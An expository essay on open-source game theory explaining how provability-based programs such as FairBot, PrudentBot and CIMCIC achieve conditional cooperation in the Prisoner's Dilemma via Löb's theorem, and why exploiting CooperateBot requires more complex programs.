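# Simplicity and exploitation in the smallest programs that cooperate conditionally

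## The open-source Prisoner's Dilemma and three meanings of simplicity

Open-source game theory studies games whose players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before they move. Its standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Players who meet only once and cannot make binding commitments have no good way to avoid mutual betrayal. These programs can avoid it, because one program's action can depend on the other's code. Since the 1980s, economists, computer scientists and logicians have designed small programs that cooperate on this basis.

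The designs differ most in how they treat an opponent that always cooperates. FairBot, a very short program, cooperates with such an opponent, while PrudentBot, which is somewhat longer, exploits it. Pressure towards simple programs might therefore also favour generous ones. Whether it does depends on what "simple" means, whether generous programs can withstand defectors, and whether exploiting unconditional cooperators is a merit at all.

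### The game

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry gives the usual story. A prosecutor offers two accomplices the same choice, to confess or to stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole, and if both stay silent they get token sentences for possessing firearms. Whatever the other does, each is better off confessing. Game theorists call silence cooperation (C) and confession defection (D). Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, put these numbers on the outcomes, the player's payoff first and the opponent's second:

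| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Switching from C to D raises a player's payoff by one unit, whatever the opponent does, and lowers the opponent's by two. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. The game is one-shot, so neither player can retaliate in a later round.

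### Submitting a program

Suppose now that each player submits a program instead of choosing C or D. A computer gives each program the text of the other, runs both, and assigns the players' payoffs according to the programs' outputs. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) based this version of the game on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

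A program equilibrium is a pair of submitted programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. It is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game of choosing programs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, write the condition as U(π*, ρ*) ≥ U(π′, ρ*), where U is a player's payoff, π* and ρ* are the two programs in the pair, and π′ is any replacement for π*; the same must hold for the other player. A replacement that earns exactly as much therefore does not break the equilibrium. Critch words the definition more strictly and requires every replacement to earn less. The difference matters because a population of programs can change through replacements that earn the same payoff.

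CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, whatever their input. Access to source code adds equilibria, but mutual defection by two DefectBots is still one of them, because no program can earn more than 1 against DefectBot.

The oldest of the added equilibria uses CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. (A program can obtain its own text by "quining", the trick that lets a program print its own source.) Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and earn 2 each. If one player switches to any other text, the remaining CliqueBot defects and the switcher earns at most 1. The pair passes even Critch's strict test, because every switch lowers the switcher's payoff.

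That strictness is also its flaw. Critch points out that adding a comment to one copy, which doesn't change what the program does, makes the two copies defect against each other. J. V. Howard, who proposed such a program in 1988, had already seen that a few extra spaces would have the same effect, as van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) recount in *Program equilibrium*. R. Preston McAfee had independently arrived at the same design in 1984, but wrote it as a formula in the language of recursion theory, while Howard used BASIC. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues observe in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that the two programs would have defected against each other.

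A program could include a list of acceptable texts, but then somebody has to foresee every partner. It could compare what programs do instead of how they are written, but van der Hoek and colleagues note that no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike. If each program simulates the other, the simulations nest without end. A program can instead look for a proof about the opponent's move in this game, which is all that matters.

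### Provability, PA+1 and Löb's theorem

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can translate a claim about a program's output into a claim about whole numbers, so PA yields proofs about programs too. The notation PA ⊢ φ means that the sentence φ has a proof from these axioms.

The formula □φ means "some number encodes a proof of φ." It can be written as an ordinary sentence of arithmetic because Kurt Gödel showed how to give every proof a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* entry reads the box as "is provable in" the chosen theory. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes □φ, which can itself appear as a step in a PA proof, from PA ⊢ φ, which is a claim that people make about PA from outside.

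Real programs cannot search forever, so □φ has a bounded version, □ₖφ, which means "φ has a proof of at most k characters". The outcome can depend on k. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) considers a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Against DefectBot, with a limit of 10 characters, the program finds no proof, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

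PA+1 is PA with the added axiom ¬□⊥, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The axiom means that PA is consistent, which PA itself cannot prove if it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The two systems differ even on DefectBot, the simplest opponent. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but it does not prove that *there is no proof* in PA of DefectBot cooperating, because an inconsistent PA would prove every statement and PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency. PA+1 can prove that there is no such proof because it assumes that PA is consistent. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the distinction essential. PrudentBot relies on it because one of its two checks is a search for a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

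Löb's theorem, proved by Martin Löb in 1955, reads:

If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

In words, PA proves "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it also proves φ. This is surprising, because the implication seems harmless for every sentence. But when φ is ⊥, the implication becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is the statement that PA is consistent. The theorem therefore implies that if PA could prove its own consistency, it would also prove a contradiction.

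For programs, the theorem is useful in the other direction, because a program can make some sentences true by proving them. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. When it plays against a copy of itself, "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is such a sentence.

### Being cheated and forgoing a gain

Barasz and colleagues call a program X unexploitable if there is no program Y such that X cooperates with Y while Y defects against X. A program can also do badly by failing to take a gain available from a naive opponent, and people use the word "exploit" for this case too. The two outcomes are in different cells of the payoff table, shown here with only the program's own payoff.

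| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Program cooperates** | 2 (a forgone gain of 1, if the opponent would have cooperated anyway) | 0 (cheated; an unexploitable program never lands here) |
| **Program defects** | 3 (takes the gain) | 1 |

A program that is safe from being cheated can still cheat others, as a pair of programs from Critch and colleagues illustrates. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is FairBot with a limit on proof length. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") is the program from the budget example above. DupocBot cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates, so it never gets 0, provided the proof system proves only true statements. By the same reasoning, CupodBot never gets 3, since it defects only after finding a proof that its opponent defects. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when the two meet with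 equal budgets, DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

A forgone gain is harder to spot than a payoff of 0, because the upper left cell shows 2 for mutual cooperation whether or not a player could have earned more. Two CliqueBots earn 2 each and forgo nothing, since a player who submitted a defector instead would have got 1. A program that earns 2 against CooperateBot forgoes 1, since CooperateBot cooperates with every program and a defector would have got 3. Whether a player in mutual cooperation has forgone a gain therefore depends on whether the opponent would have cooperated regardless of the player's program.

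By that test FairBot forgoes a gain, and Barasz and colleagues write that it "wastes utility" on CooperateBot. LaVictoire and colleagues count this as a flaw that CliqueBot avoids. They are right, but CliqueBot avoids it only because it defects against every program whose text differs from its own, including CooperateBot. It is harder to earn 3 against CooperateBot while still cooperating with conditional cooperators that somebody else wrote.

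### Length, depth and running cost

The most straightforward measure of simplicity is the length of a program's source code in characters. CooperateBot and DefectBot each need one instruction. CliqueBot and FairBot each need one condition, and PrudentBot needs two. But length also depends on which functions the programming language provides. Critch and colleagues write out all their programs in Python except for the function that checks whether a string is a valid proof. FairBot is about as short as CliqueBot if the language includes that function, but far longer if each player has to write it.

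Depth measures a program's structure. Barasz and colleagues study modal agents, programs whose action depends only on what can be proved about the opponent's actions. They give each agent a rank, which counts the layers of simpler third programs it refers to. FairBot has rank 0, and PrudentBot has rank 1 because it checks how the opponent would act against DefectBot. Scott Garrabrant's count, in a post on the Alignment Forum, includes nested boxes (provability operators) as well as the depth of any third programs. It gives CooperateBot and DefectBot depth 0, FairBot 1 and PrudentBot 2.

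Rank and depth are different measures, although they never put any two of these four programs in opposite orders. A commenter on the forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* illustrated the difference with a program that cooperates when PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This program has rank 0 because it mentions no third program, but its boxes nest two deep.

A program can also be simple in the sense that it takes few steps to run. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, multiplies a player's payoff by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps the player's program takes and δ is a number just below 1, such as 1 − 10⁻¹². With that δ and the payoffs used here, mutual cooperation after about 700 billion steps is worth no more than instant mutual defection.

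| Program | Conditions | Rank | Depth | Work when run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot, DefectBot | none | 0 | 0 | none |
| CliqueBot | one | not a modal agent | not a modal agent | compare two texts |
| FairBot | one | 0 | 1 | search for one proof |
| PrudentBot | two | 1 | 2 | search for two proofs, one of them in PA+1 |

Short programs can take a very long time to run. Raising DupocBot's limit from a billion characters to a trillion adds three digits to its source and makes the longest proofs in its search a thousand times longer. The search that Critch and colleagues define goes through all strings in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Even a two-letter alphabet has more than a trillion strings of 40 letters, so on Fortnow's terms such a search uses up the benefit of cooperating before it reaches any proof of interest.

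A longer program can also take less time to run. Critch and colleagues remark that two DupocBots finish in a fraction of a second if the search happens to try the right proof first. A player can arrange that by writing the proof into the program, which makes the program longer by the length of the proof. It is not known in general how long a proof two FairBots need. Levine lists as an open problem whether the required budget grows only polynomially with program length.

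### Simplicity as a way to coordinate

Simplicity might matter even if it saved no effort. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce every feasible pair of average payoffs in which each player gets at least what they can guarantee themselves, which is 1 in this game. Two players who cannot talk to each other therefore have a huge number of equilibria to choose from, and a wrong guess about the other's choice can mean mutual defection.

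A focal design is one that people in this position are likely to choose because it stands out, just as two travellers who forgot to agree on a meeting place might both try the main station. The shortest program that does a job is a natural candidate, because two people who both look for it have a fair chance of finding the same one. There are countless longer programs, and the choice among them is mostly arbitrary.

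Howard and McAfee both found CliqueBot, but this would not have helped them cooperate, because CliqueBot needs its exact text to be focal, down to the spaces. Programs that judge each other by behaviour require much less agreement, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) reports that the various proof-based designs mostly cooperate with one another. Some anecdotal evidence also suggests that people converge on FairBot. *Is there only one FairBot?* describes several conditions for cooperating that seemed new, including one by James Payor, but all turned out to be logically equivalent to FairBot's.

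The argument does not rule out DefectBot, which is simpler than any of these programs, is in equilibrium with itself, and stands out at least as well. Simplicity can single out FairBot only for players who have already restricted themselves to programs that are unexploitable and cooperate with their own copies, and who count proof search as part of the language.

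## Logical proofs: FairBot and other short conditional cooperators

A program that is unexploitable and cooperates with its own copies can hardly be simpler than FairBot. CliqueBot also does both, by comparing the opponent's source code with its own. Among programs that instead reason about the opponent's move, FairBot has the shortest rule. The proofs that FairBot has these two properties also show why it can't get the extra point for defecting against CooperateBot.

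### FairBot's rule

In symbols, FairBot's rule for playing against an opponent X is:

FairBot(X) = C ↔ □[X(FairBot) = C]

Here X(FairBot) is the move that X makes after reading FairBot's source code.

FairBot is unexploitable for the same reason as DupocBot. It cooperates only when PA proves that X cooperates, so if PA proves only true statements, FairBot never earns 0. This holds for any X, including long programs designed to exploit FairBot. Duclaux and colleagues used Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof, to check the DupocBot version of the argument for every limit on proof length.

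This kind of safety is easy to achieve, since DefectBot has it too. It is harder to determine whether FairBot ever cooperates with a program as cautious as itself.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Critch and colleagues asked audiences totalling about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DupocBots would do against each other. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted that both programs would run out their searches and defect. The usual reasoning is that each program needs a proof about the other, which needs a proof about the first, and no finite proof can contain the whole chain. Mutual defection is also consistent with the definitions, since two programs that find no proof and defect have both followed their rule.

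Löb's theorem shows that a proof exists anyway. Barasz and colleagues give a version of the result for two separately written programs, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. They credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁".

1. PA ⊢ (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A)
2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B)
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B)
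4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B)
5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B

In line 1, FairBot₂ cooperates if A has a proof and FairBot₁ cooperates if B has one, and PA can establish both facts from the source code. Line 2 combines them, so if both sentences have proofs, both programs cooperate. Line 3 holds because a proof of "A and B" becomes a proof of A, or of B, with one more step. (Barasz and colleagues call this line a tautology, but strictly it is a fact about proofs.) Line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3 and has the form that Löb's theorem requires, □φ → φ, with "both cooperate" as φ. The theorem then gives line 5. PA therefore proves both A and B, so each program finds the proof it is searching for and cooperates.

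The proof of Löb's theorem replaces the endless chain of nested sentences with a single sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "if Ψ has a proof, then φ." Suppose Ψ has a proof. PA can then also prove that Ψ has a proof, and from these two it can prove φ. By the theorem's assumption, φ is then true. This shows that if Ψ has a proof, then φ, which is Ψ itself. So PA has proved Ψ, and φ follows.

The five lines don't compare the programs' texts, so the two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. They can even use different axioms. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot which searches for proofs in PA+1 cooperates with one whose axioms include the statement that PA is *inconsistent*. The two systems contradict each other, but both contain PA, which is enough for the argument.

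The outcome depends on what the programs search for. CupodBot looks for a proof of defection instead of cooperation. Critch and colleagues showed that two CupodBots with a large enough limit defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds friendlier, because the sentence that proves itself is now "both defect". They earn 1 each, while two DupocBots earn 2 each.

DupocBot also needs a large limit. With a very small one, it can't complete any proof and defects against its copy. Critch proved that cooperation occurs above some threshold, but did not determine its value. Levine suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, and tabulating the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

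### The point FairBot forgoes

CooperateBot's only instruction is to cooperate, so its action doesn't depend on FairBot's, and PA has a very short proof that it cooperates with FairBot. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, which earns it 2 instead of the 3 it would get by defecting.

FairBot cannot avoid this, because its rule depends only on whether PA proves that the opponent cooperates. PA proves this for both CooperateBot and another FairBot, so FairBot must treat them alike. The two differ only in what they would have done to some other program in FairBot's place, which FairBot doesn't check. As Critch notes, a DupocBot whose limit is too small for the proof about CooperateBot defects and earns 3. But CooperateBot is about the easiest program to prove anything about, so a limit that small presumably leaves DupocBot with no program to cooperate with.

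FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because CooperateBot's cooperation is easy to prove, not out of kindness. CupodBot also cooperates, but DupocBot can't prove that it will, so DupocBot defects and gets the full 3.

### Six short formulas

The definitions, the theorems of Gödel and Löb, and the assumption that PA proves no falsehoods are enough to work out how much simpler a program could be and still do what FairBot does.

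Let p stand for "my opponent cooperates with me". A program's rule is a formula about p, and the program cooperates when the formula is true. The formula can't be plain p, because "cooperate if and only if the opponent does" doesn't determine what two copies do. It can't be plain not-p either, because two copies would have to do opposite things, although they are the same program with the same input. So p has to be inside a box. With at most one box, and negation as the only other symbol, there are six different rules. The table gives each program's payoff against three opponents.

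| Cooperates when | In words | Own copy | DefectBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always true | CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| always false | DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| □p | there is a proof that the opponent cooperates (FairBot) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| ¬□p | there is no proof that the opponent cooperates | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| □¬p | there is a proof that the opponent defects | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ¬□¬p | there is no proof that the opponent defects (CupodBot without a limit) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

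The first three rows follow from what has come before. The other three need some work.

**¬□p.** Against its own copy, this program's cooperation is equivalent to the statement that PA can't prove it cooperates. That is a Gödel sentence, which is true but not provable in PA, so the copies cooperate. DefectBot beats the program because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. FairBot beats it too. If PA proved that the program cooperates, FairBot would find the proof and cooperate. PA could confirm this by tracing the computation, so the program would defect, which contradicts the proof. So there is no such proof, and FairBot defects. PA doesn't prove that FairBot cooperates, since that would be false, so the program cooperates and earns 0.

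The perverse rule **□¬p** cooperates only if it proves that its opponent defects, so it earns 0 against DefectBot. It defects against its copy, because both make the same move and it could cooperate only after proving that the copy defects. To cooperate with FairBot, it would need a proof that FairBot's search fails. With such a proof, PA would in effect prove its own consistency, which it can't do, so both programs defect.

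**¬□¬p** cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. By Löb's theorem, two copies defect against each other. The program also defects against DefectBot, because it can prove that DefectBot defects. It cooperates with FairBot, because it can't prove that FairBot's proof search fails. FairBot would have to prove that the program cooperates, which means proving that some other proof doesn't exist, and this can't be proved in PA. FairBot therefore defects, and the program earns 0.

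Three of the six rules cooperate with their own copies, and two never earn 0. Only □p does both, and it is also the shortest rule that refers to the opponent.

A comment under *Is there only one FairBot?* extends the result to every rank-0 formula of depth 1, with any mixture of "and", "or" and "not". Either PA is inconsistent and proves everything, or it is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates, that it defects, or neither. A rule of depth 1 can only assign a move to each of these four cases, so there are just 16 rules. An unexploitable program must defect when a consistent PA proves that the opponent defects. It must also defect when PA proves neither, because some opponents always defect but PA can't prove that they do. One example is the opponent that cooperates only if PA proves a contradiction.

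This leaves four rules, two of which never cooperate unless PA is inconsistent. The other two differ only in what they do if PA is inconsistent, but that difference decides whether they can cooperate with themselves. FairBot would cooperate if PA were inconsistent. The variant that would defect makes its cooperation conditional on PA's consistency, which PA can't prove, so neither of two copies ever finds the proof it searches for.

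At depth 2, FairBot is no longer the only unexploitable program that cooperates with its copy. The comment's counterexample is □□p, the rank-0 program with two nested boxes, and adding more boxes gives infinitely many similar programs. Like FairBot, they cooperate with CooperateBot, so the extra depth doesn't recover the point lost by not defecting against it.

### Other routes to a short cooperator

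Several people have proposed short cooperators with different rules. Two of these rules refer to the program's own move, so let x stand for "I cooperate".

| Design | Rule | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | □p | 2 | 1 |
| CIMCIC | □(x → p) | 2 | 1 |
| Payor's condition | □(□x → p) | 2 | 1 |
| Epsilon-grounded FairBot | cooperate with probability ε; otherwise simulate the opponent and copy its move | 2 | 1 − ε on average |

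CIMCIC stands for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent". DupocBot checks whether the opponent will cooperate, but a careful player might want to know whether the opponent will cooperate *if the player does*, so Critch and colleagues devised CIMCIC. They proved that it is unexploitable and that, for large limits, it cooperates with copies of itself and with DupocBot.

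CIMCIC also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates unconditionally, and so forgoes the same point as FairBot. The conditional it has to prove is "if I cooperate, CooperateBot cooperates". In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its second half is true, so this one is true and easy to prove. It doesn't cover what CooperateBot would do if CIMCIC defected, so proving it doesn't show that CooperateBot's cooperation is unconditional.

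James Payor's condition asks for a proof that the opponent would cooperate if the program's own cooperation had a proof. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* presents it as the cleanest of several arrangements for two players. The idea behind it is a lemma that Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains for a whole group. Let g mean "everyone in the group cooperates". If PA proves □(□g → g) → g, then it proves g. The proof is short enough to give here:

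1. g → (□g → g), a tautology.
2. □g → □(□g → g), because PA can carry the tautology inside the box.
3. □(□g → g) → g, the assumption.
4. □g → g, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□g → g), because line 4 now has a proof.
6. g, from lines 5 and 3.

Critch reads □g → g as trustworthiness, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it does. On this reading, the proof assumes that the group cooperates once it has verified that it is trustworthy. The proof needs no special sentence like Ψ because the condition for cooperating already has the required form.

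*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* gives the length of its proof as about six lines of logic, compared with 18 for the older route. The 18 lines include proving Löb's theorem itself, so a program with the theorem built in would save much less.

### One FairBot in several notations

With unlimited proofs, Payor's condition and a definition that Slepnev posted are both equivalent to FairBot's condition. *Is there only one FairBot?* shows this with a method that also covers CIMCIC.

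CIMCIC's rule defines x in terms of x, so the first thing to know is whether it has more than one solution. It doesn't. Barasz and colleagues cite a theorem of provability logic which states that when x occurs only inside boxes, any two solutions are provably equivalent. It is therefore enough to guess a solution and check it. Take FairBot's rule, □p, as the guess and put it in place of x. CIMCIC's definition, x ↔ □(x → p), becomes

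□p ↔ □(□p → p)

The left-to-right direction is trivial, because a proof of p extends to a proof that anything implies p. The right-to-left direction is Löb's theorem, in the form that PA itself can prove. So x is equivalent to □p, and CIMCIC is FairBot.

Payor's condition becomes □p ↔ □(□□p → p) and passes the same test with one extra step. So does a program that cooperates if it can prove that both players will make the same move. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* ends with a similar discovery, that "the core mechanism really does echo Löb's theorem". According to a later note on the same page, these constructions still have better foundations, but the note doesn't fully explain why.

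The equivalence can fail against an opponent that compares program texts, like CliqueBot. It can also fail under a tight limit on proof length, because the programs try to prove different sentences, and one may have a much shorter proof than another. *Comparing Payor & Löb* argues that the approaches also differ in practice, because Payor's looks easier to extend to reasoning with probabilities.

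### Simulating instead of proving

Epsilon-grounded FairBot is a different program, with no axioms or proof checker, and in ordinary code it is shorter than any of the others. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives it in a few lines of Python. It cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and returns the opponent's move.

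The random element prevents an infinite loop. When two copies meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on until one of the simulated programs happens to cooperate without running another simulation. Every program above it in the chain then copies that move, so both players cooperate with certainty. The chain averages 1/ε calls, or 100 calls if ε is 0.01.

Against CooperateBot, both branches end in cooperation and the program earns 2, as the proof-based designs do. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so strictly speaking it is exploitable. With the payoffs used here, DefectBot earns 1 + 2ε on average against it, which is no more than the 2 from mutual cooperation as long as ε is at most 1/2. A small ε makes the loss to defectors negligible but lengthens the simulation.

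Simulation also has an advantage unrelated to length. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that proofs are hard to find if the opponent is something like a large neural network, which is easy to run but hard to interpret. But simulation scales badly to more players. With n opponents to simulate, each call to the program leads to n(1 − ε) further calls, so with two or more opponents and a small ε the calls multiply instead of dying out.

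*A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes two failed attempts to do without nested simulation. The first program cooperates with any opponent that cooperates with CooperateBot. It is very short but very easy to exploit, because an opponent only has to recognise CooperateBot, cooperate with it and defect in the real game. The second program edits the opponent's code, replacing each simulation of the player with the answer "cooperate", and then checks whether the edited code can still defect. It cooperates with epsilon-grounded FairBot but defects against its own copy, because the copy contains no simulation to replace.

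### Designs that cooperate with one another

Designers can choose different programs from this group and still achieve mutual cooperation. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Caspar Oesterheld considers FairBot, CIMCIC, ε-grounded FairBot and a version of PrudentBot that tolerates a little random cooperation. Every pairing of the four produces mutual cooperation and is a program equilibrium, provided that ε is small enough and PrudentBot's tolerance is at least ε.

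The match between FairBot and epsilon-grounded FairBot shows how a prover and a simulator can cooperate. If PA proves that the simulator cooperates, FairBot cooperates. The simulator then cooperates too, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. PA can therefore prove that if the simulator's cooperation is provable, the simulator cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the simulator cooperates, so both programs cooperate. CIMCIC doesn't need the theorem, because it looks for a proof that the simulator will cooperate if CIMCIC does, and this is obvious from the simulator's code.

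Critch had already proved a broader result for programs that limit proof length. He calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters that its opponent cooperates, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's source code and G is an increasing function. The limit is therefore higher for longer opponents. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs with sufficiently large limits cooperate, even if different people wrote them.

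CliqueBot and all four designs defect against each other. Cooperation with other programs can fail for less obvious reasons. FairBot won't cooperate with a program whose cooperation has no proof, even if the program does cooperate. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that simulates its opponent for one second and defects if there is no answer by then, so it will defect against an opponent that would have cooperated but takes too long to simulate.

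Compatibility does not favor the generous designs over PrudentBot, which also belongs to the group and reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot just as another FairBot would.

### Is FairBot focal?

If players do look for a single standard design, FairBot is an obvious candidate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "canonical example" of a program that reasons about its opponent, and Duclaux and colleagues use the same words for DupocBot. Levine chose the FairBot theorem to introduce mathematicians to the subject.

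This is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers who need an example tend to take the one in the papers they cite, and these researchers all cite Barasz and colleagues. They were also choosing a program to explain, which favours a simple one regardless of how well it plays. None of them had to guess what an unknown opponent would submit.

The repeated rediscovery of the same rule is better evidence, though the discoveries were not fully independent. Slepnev's draft reached Barasz and colleagues before they published, and Critch both wrote about Payor's lemma and helped design CIMCIC. The strongest evidence is the count of 16 rules, because it doesn't depend on whether the researchers influenced each other. Anyone who searches the rules of depth 1 for an unexploitable program that cooperates with its copies will end up with FairBot.

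They also have to know that it works. A player who made the usual mistake of thinking that two DupocBots defect against each other would expect them to earn 1 each, the same as two DefectBots, and would have little reason to submit the longer program.

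## Logical proofs: what exploiting CooperateBot requires

To earn 3 from CooperateBot and still cooperate with FairBot, a program must distinguish between them. PrudentBot does this by checking how its opponent would treat DefectBot, since CooperateBot would cooperate with DefectBot and FairBot would not.

### PrudentBot's two checks

Barasz and colleagues define the program like this, with X as the opponent:

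```
PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X cooperates with PrudentBot"
    and PA+1 proves "X defects against DefectBot":
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

As a modal formula, the rule is:

PrudentBot(X) = C ↔ □[X(PrudentBot) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [X(DefectBot) = D])

The second half expresses a search in PA+1 without a new symbol, because a proof in PA+1 is a proof in PA that may assume PA's consistency, ¬□⊥.

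PrudentBot's first check is FairBot's whole rule, and its second check can only add defections, so PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. Against DefectBot, the first check fails and both programs defect. Against CooperateBot, the first check succeeds but the second fails because the statement it tries to prove is false, so PrudentBot defects and earns 3.

Proving that PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other takes more steps. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because it can prove that FairBot's search fails. PA can verify this PA+1 proof, so PA proves that PrudentBot's second search succeeds. PrudentBot's rule therefore reduces to "cooperate if there is a proof that FairBot cooperates with me", which is the same rule FairBot uses. The argument from Löb's theorem for two FairBots then applies unchanged, so both programs cooperate.

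A copy of PrudentBot also passes the second check, because PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. Two PrudentBots therefore cooperate. The table gives the payoff of the program in each row.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

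PrudentBot's row has the highest number in every column. It differs from FairBot's row only in the CooperateBot column, where PrudentBot gets one extra point, so the case for the longer program depends on how often CooperateBot appears and whether taking that point from it is good.

### Why the second search runs in PA+1

Barasz and colleagues also describe a way to work out these games without writing proofs, and two of them used it in a computer program that checked the paper's results. In its simplest form, the method fills in each program's move level by level. Level 0 is the hypothetical case in which PA is inconsistent, so every search succeeds. At each later level, a search in PA succeeds if the sentence it is trying to prove is true at all lower levels. A search in PA+1 skips level 0, because PA+1 assumes PA is consistent. The real outcome is the move each program settles on.

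| Level | FairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against CooperateBot | PrudentBot against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C | C |
| 1 | D | D | C | C |
| 2 and above | D | D | D | C |

PrudentBot runs its second search in PA+1 because of the entry at level 0 of the first column. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot would find a "proof" that DefectBot cooperates, and so would cooperate with it. A search in PA for "FairBot defects against DefectBot" fails because it has to cover level 0, where the sentence is false. A search in PA+1 starts at level 1, where the sentence is true. If PrudentBot ran its second search in PA, it would defect against FairBot and, by the same reasoning, against its own copy.

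A program that searches in PA+1 for a single proof of both facts would cooperate with FairBot but defect against its own copy, because the copy's defection against DefectBot depends on the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 can't prove. The second search therefore has to run in a stronger system than the first.

The other shortcut is to check whether PA has *no* proof that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. This doesn't require PA+1, and it gives the right answer for both CooperateBot and FairBot. But PA can't prove that no such proof exists, so FairBot would never find a proof that the agent cooperates with it, and would defect.

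PA+1 is the weakest system that works, but Barasz and colleagues point out that using a stronger one in the second check would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe. The next system, PA+2, is PA with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and higher systems follow the same pattern. A comment under *Is there only one FairBot?* gives an example of a partner that PrudentBot misses. PrudentBot defects against the program with the rule □□p, although that program is unexploitable and cooperates with its own copy. The program still cooperates with DefectBot at level 1, so only PA+2 can prove that it defects. PrudentBot and this program each earn 1, where two FairBot-like programs might have earned 2.

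### Why rank 0 is not enough

The reference to DefectBot looks like a patch, and Barasz and colleagues call such references to other programs "a bit clunky". But they proved that no rank-0 modal agent can exploit CooperateBot while provably cooperating with FairBot. If PA proves that a rank-0 modal agent cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that it cooperates with CooperateBot.

X has rank 0, so its rule is a formula φ(p) in which p, the statement "the opponent cooperates with X", appears only inside boxes.

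1. When the opponent is CooperateBot, PA proves p. So X cooperates with CooperateBot exactly if φ(true) holds.
2. Suppose PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. PA can check that proof, so it also proves that the proof exists.
3. FairBot cooperates whenever such a proof exists. So PA proves p when the opponent is FairBot, too.
4. In both games p is provably equivalent to "true", and provably equivalent sentences can replace each other even inside a box. X's rule therefore comes to φ(true) in both games, and X makes the same move.

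Every rank-0 program that reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot satisfies the assumption in step 2, because FairBot cooperates only with programs whose cooperation PA can prove. All of these programs therefore forgo the gain from exploiting CooperateBot.

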